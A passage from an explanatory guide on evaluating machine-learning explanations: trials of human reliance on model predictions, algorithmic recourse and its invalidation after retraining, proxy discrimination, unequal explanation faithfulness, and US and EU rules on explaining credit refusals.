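Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are right. In this invented trial, one group of staff sees the predictions alone and another also sees explanations:

| Model's prediction | Cases | Staff correct, prediction alone | Staff correct, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 792 (88%) | 837 (93%) |
| Wrong | 100 | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
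| All | 1,000 | 842 (84.2%) | 867 (86.7%) |

The explanations raise average accuracy by 2.5 points, but staff now correct 30 of the model's errors instead of 50. The model alone would score 90%, so the main reason to keep people involved is to catch its errors. Reporting only the average would make the explanations look like a success, even though they have made staff worse at catching those errors.

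The explanations prevent 45 mistakes and cause 20, so they do net harm if each mistake they cause is more than 2.25 times as harmful as each one they prevent. If the model's error rate is 20%, the explanations cause as many mistakes as they prevent, and above that rate they lower users' average accuracy. A model that relies on a shortcut could easily exceed 20% at a new hospital, when its users most need to notice its errors.

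### Designing a trial before release

A trial has to reproduce the decision that people will face, which means recruiting the intended users and giving them the information, interface and time limits they will have at work. If the developer wants to know whether users can manage a known fault, the useful groups are:

| Group sees | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| No prediction | Whether the model helps at all |
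| Prediction and confidence | What users do without an explanation |
| The same, with an explanation | What the explanation adds |
| Prediction and confidence, with a warning on affected cases | Whether a simpler remedy works better |
| Predictions from a retrained model, if there is one | What leaving the fault in place costs |

The group that sees predictions without explanations is the most important for judging explanations. Without it, the researchers would credit the explanations with any effect of the predictions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects differently, by revealing information in stages within each decision. This requires fewer people, but asking for an answer at each stage can change how they decide. In the apartment experiments, the coefficients no longer had a harmful effect when people estimated prices before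 seeing the model. A developer should therefore ask for an initial answer in a trial only if the finished product will also ask for one.

The cases must include wrong predictions, especially ones that the known fault causes, and participants shouldn't know which predictions are wrong. An ordinary sample may contain too few errors, so the developer can add more and later weight the results to match how often errors really occur. However, people who see many errors in a short session may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Starting with a run of mostly correct predictions, as users would probably experience, can help prevent this.

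For each group, the developer should report at least:

- the share of wrong predictions that users accept
- the share of right predictions that users reject
- final accuracy, separately for right and wrong predictions and then weighted to real use
- the time each decision takes

Ratings of trust and usefulness can't replace these trials, since participants in Bansal and colleagues' study preferred explanations that didn't improve their decisions. Xuan and colleagues recommend asking participants questions that the explanation can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option. If users fail to catch the model's errors, their answers help show whether they misread the explanation or understood it and trusted the model anyway.

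How small an effect the trial can detect depends on how many wrong predictions people judge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong predictions from 60% to 50%, each group needs about 385 independent judgements of wrong predictions. If each person judges four, about 96 people per group would be enough if all their answers were independent. But one person's answers tend to be similar, and with a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group needs about 155 people. A small pilot can reveal serious confusion but can't establish that an explanation is safe.

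The developer should also decide in advance what result would justify releasing the model unrepaired. In the earlier cost example, a fault caused 232 extra errors a month and retraining would pay for itself in about 2.6 months. If a trial showed that users caught half of those errors, 116 would remain and the payback time would double to about 5.2 months, so retraining would still be worthwhile for a model used for a year. If users caught almost none, or did worse on the affected cases than people with no prediction, it would be safer to withhold the prediction on those cases until the repair is ready.

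## Assessing effects on the people decisions are about

A loan officer who distrusts a model's prediction can overrule it, but the applicant can't and often learns only the result. Local explanations can help an auditor work out what the applicant can still do after that result.

### Whether a refused person can change the outcome

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs within their control. For a person with features $x$, they look for the cheapest action $a$ that turns a refusal into an approval:

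$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

The set $A(x)$ contains only feasible changes. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but can't lose one or become younger. Ordinary counterfactual explanations don't have these limits. For a linear model, standard optimisation software either finds the action that takes the least effort or proves that no action exists, usually in under a tenth of a second. The proof is valuable because a search that finds no action may have missed one.

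To compare people, Ustun and colleagues measure cost by the largest move in any feature's percentile rank:

$$\text{cost}(a;x)=\max_j\bigl|Q_j(x_j+a_j)-Q_j(x_j)\bigr|$$

Here $Q_j$ is the share of the population at or below a given value of feature $j$. If the minimum cost is 0.25, every action that leads to approval moves at least one feature by at least 25 percentiles.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands of pounds, subtracting twice their card debt in thousands, and subtracting 10 if they have ever defaulted. It approves scores of 20 or more. In this invented population, a £1,000 change moves a person 3 percentiles for income and 5 for debt, and people change each amount in steps of £1,000.

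| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £28,000 | £26,000 |
| Card debt | £6,000 | None |
| Ever defaulted | No | Yes |
| Score | 16 | 16 |
| Cheapest route to approval | Earn £2,000 more and repay £1,000 | Earn £4,000 more |
| Cost | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The scores are equal, but B's route is twice as demanding because B has no debt to repay and can't undo the default. If B lives on a fixed pension, B has no route.

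Ustun and colleagues found the same kind of obstacle in records of 30,000 credit-card customers, where one feature recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They trained a series of models with increasingly strong penalties on the coefficients, so that the models used fewer features. Test error hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and some people lost recourse entirely. Recording only recent defaults would remove the obstacle.

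A second audit used training data that excluded everyone under 35. Young adults faced a median cost of 0.66 under the resulting model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages, although both models approved the same share of people overall.

Some of the suggested changes were strange. One was for a 28-year-old to have a payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. One list of changes for a man in another data set included applying without his co-applicant. No lender should send out such advice uncritically, but a developer should read it carefully because, in a linear model, it means that a coefficient has the opposite sign from the one most people would expect.

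### Reasons that don't help

Lenders usually give applicants a list of important features instead of actions to take. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested how often such a list contains a feature that would help. They define a feature's responsiveness as the share of feasible changes to it that would bring approval on their own. In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would bring approval, but having one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1 because adding one always brings approval, and age scores 0.

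These results are for two models of home-equity credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company. Each explanation listed the four features with the highest scores.

| Share of refused people | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Could win approval by changing one feature | 41.0% | 25.3% |
| Would have to change several at once | 36.8% | 21.6% |
| Could not win approval | 22.2% | 53.1% |
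| SHAP listed no feature that would help on its own | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| LIME listed no feature that would help on its own | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The bottom two rows slightly understate the methods' performance, because no list could have passed this test for people without a single-feature route. Both methods still did poorly among the 41% who had one under logistic regression. SHAP listed at least one helpful feature for about 55% of them, and LIME for about 18%. Dropping unchangeable features from the SHAP lists reduced the failures only from 77.3% to 70.3%.

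The recourse figures are also optimistic. Cheon and colleagues excluded only changes that nobody could make, so the figures can include changes that a particular person couldn't afford.

A notice that names a helpful feature can still mislead if it leaves out the direction or size of the change needed. On another data set, a boosted-tree model refused someone who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and, if only their income changed, would have been approved only by earning at least $581 less. These are probably faults in the model, and a SHAP score would not reveal either of them.

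### When retraining breaks the advice

Applicants need time to follow advice about recourse, and the lender may replace the model in the meantime. Suppose applicant A earns £2,000 more and repays £1,000, but a retrained model subtracts 2.5 points per £1,000 of debt instead of 2. A's new score is 30 − 12.5 = 17.5, and the lender refuses A again.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it turned down, then trained the same kind of model on newer or corrected data and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. They generated the advice with Ustun and colleagues' method and with Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search.

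| Model | Bail records, 1978 to 1980: Ustun | Bail records: Wachter | Corrected credit records: Ustun | Corrected credit records: Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.6% | 98.3% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.05% | 0.7% | 35% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 23.7% |
| Support vector machine | 3.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No model or method reliably produces advice that still works after retraining. Logistic regression was about 95% accurate on both sets of bail records, yet almost all the advice from the old model failed under the new one. Developers therefore can't infer the failure rate from accuracy and have to test the old advice on the new model.

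Advice that asks for only small changes is especially fragile because it takes people only just past the threshold. For a linear model, Rawal and colleagues estimate the share of advice that fails as $1-e^{-\rho\delta}$, where $\delta$ is how far the threshold moves against applicants and $1/\rho$ is the average margin by which the advice clears it. With an average margin of 2 points, a move of 1 point invalidates about 39% of the advice. The formula assumes that most margins are small and a few are large.

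Asking people to clear the threshold by a wider margin gives some protection against the advice becoming invalid, but requires more effort from them. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that even advice designed to be robust can fail when there are trends in the population, although forecasts from historical data help. Advice can also fail when places are limited, because everyone who follows it competes for the same places. Ceccon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulates this competition and designs advice to stay valid for a set period.

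Rawal and colleagues studied changes in data, not repairs of shortcuts. A repair may well be harder on people who were advised to change the shortcut feature, because it is meant to stop the model from using that feature. Sometimes that advice should stop working. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* describes a hypothetical university that scores applicants by the number of books their family owns. Buying 1,000 books would raise an applicant's score without making them a better student.

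### Protected traits and their proxies

Anti-discrimination law protects traits such as sex, race and age. A proxy is another feature that carries information about such a trait. Suppose a lender's model doesn't receive applicants' sex but subtracts 100 points for a career break, which 40% of women and 10% of men have had. Women then score 30 points lower than men on average, all else being equal.

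Shapley values can show which features account for this difference, because they split the gap between two groups' average scores exactly into one contribution per feature. Here the career break contributes all 30 points.

Sex contributes nothing only because the model never receives it, so the zero doesn't show that the model is fair. If the auditor added sex as a feature, conditional Shapley values would give it some credit, but, as with the portable scanner, they could do so even if the model relied on sound evidence. Someone may also have built the model to produce reassuring explanations.

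Leaving a trait such as gender out of a model does not make recourse, the ability to change the model's decision, equally easy for different groups. Ustun and colleagues trained a credit model without gender and compared men and women with similar predicted risks and the same actual outcome. Recourse could still be harder for one group than for the other.

To judge the model's use of career breaks, an auditor needs the refusal rate for each sex and evidence on whether people with breaks repay less often than similar people without them. If people with breaks repay at least as often, the feature is a shortcut with a discriminatory effect. If they repay less often, the lender still has to decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies the difference in refusal rates between the sexes, which attributions can't show.

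### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An audit based on explanations has a further problem if the explanations are less faithful for some people than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often a surrogate gave the same answer as the model it was meant to explain. They used data on income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

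The largest gap was for LIME explanations of a neural network that predicted bar-exam results. For the racial group with the lowest agreement between the explanations and the network, agreement was 21.4 percentage points below the average. With a logistic regression model, the gap was only 2 points. On the income data, LIME's agreement with a neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but on the intensive-care and reoffending data, the gaps between groups were at most 2.4 points.

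SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its values always add up to the model's output. They can still mislead people about what would happen if a feature changed, as with the three blood-test models. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited explanations of the intensive-care model to fewer features, SHAP also had gaps. Credit notices usually list only a few reasons, so the results for explanations with fewer features are more relevant to applicants.

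Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that such errors can distort a fairness audit. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, while its surrogate approves 55% and 45%. The surrogate then shows a gap of 10 points instead of 20. An auditor should count the model's own decisions, which is also easier.

The gaps seem to depend partly on proxies for the protected group. In all four data sets, the other features predicted who belonged to that group better than chance. When the researchers kept only ten intensive-care features with almost no information about sex, the accuracy gaps for the global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's surrogate got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets.

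How much the gaps hurt anyone is less certain. In a simulation of law-school admissions, less faithful explanations led to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. But the simulation's error rates came from Bansal and colleagues' experiments on other tasks, and no admissions officers took part.

### What people must be told

In the United States, a creditor that refuses an application must give the applicant its "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered, but the creditor need not explain how or why those factors counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in a 2022 circular that these requirements apply when creditors use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the underlying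 duty remains, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

The rules on proxies changed more. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ended liability under that regulation for neutral policies that disproportionately harm a protected group without justification. It took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The consumer-law organisation NCLC objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent legal authority.

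Lenders still can't deliberately use a neutral feature as a stand-in for a protected trait. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* reproduces the proposed text of this exception, and the CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports that lenders can still be liable for unintended effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under some state laws. So for an unsecured loan, an accidental proxy such as the career break may no longer breach the federal credit rules, but the lender would still have to disclose it if it was a principal reason for refusal.

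In the European Union, the main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

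That ruling interprets the EU's data protection law and concerns automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. It gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for others. Since Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, it is unclear whether a credit applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

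### Whether people can spot an error

One purpose of these notices is to let people correct mistakes in their records. Shanklin and colleagues show how an accurate calculation can defeat this purpose. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. A missed payment adds 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

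The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the enquiries. But if the card-use figure is wrong, correcting it would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor, and the applicant has no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing just one would then change nothing, so both would rank at zero.

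This argument does not come from a trial, and Cheon and colleagues' experiments also involved no applicants. The closest evidence comes from Xuan and colleagues' study of credit-limit decisions, where people without the chatbot usually failed to recognise questions that feature scores couldn't answer. But those participants were judging invented applicants, and people checking their own records might do better because they know things that no explanation contains, such as whether they missed a payment. A fair test would plant errors in realistic records, give people different notices, and count how many errors they find and successfully challenge.

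### Using the audit to decide on retraining

An audit may show that the developer needs to fix the explanation rather than the model. If LIME's explanations are less faithful to the model for one group, the developer can change the explanation method first, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that gaps persisted even after they made the underlying models fairer. But if the model itself rewards late payments or refuses people for a default they can never undo, better notices won't help much, and the developer should change the features and retrain.

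Candidate models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in recourse, so the developer should audit each one before choosing. The audit should compare refusal rates, error rates and how much people in each group must change to be approved. It should also count the people each new model would refuse even after they followed the current model's advice. Suppose 300 people are following that advice, and a new model would still refuse 120 of them once they had done everything asked. The lender could honour the old advice for a fixed period, or count those 120 broken promises as a drawback of retraining. Waiting also has drawbacks, because the faulty model keeps refusing people and giving new advice.

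Some of the evidence for that decision has to come from outside the model. A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so a wrongful refusal can look like a success in its records. Approving a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold would provide some of the missing outcomes. The lender should also follow people who acted on its advice. If they are approved and then default unusually often, the advice changed their scores without changing their ability to repay.

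An auditor also can't learn from percentiles what a change means in someone's life. Earning £4,000 more may mean overtime for one person and giving up the care of a relative for another. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where participants discussed a tool for screening rental applications. They expected brokers and experienced applicants to use its explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would keep being rejected. But the 33 participants were developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. To learn whether tenants understand a notice, can afford to act on it or know how to challenge it, a developer has to ask tenants, preferably before choosing the model's features.
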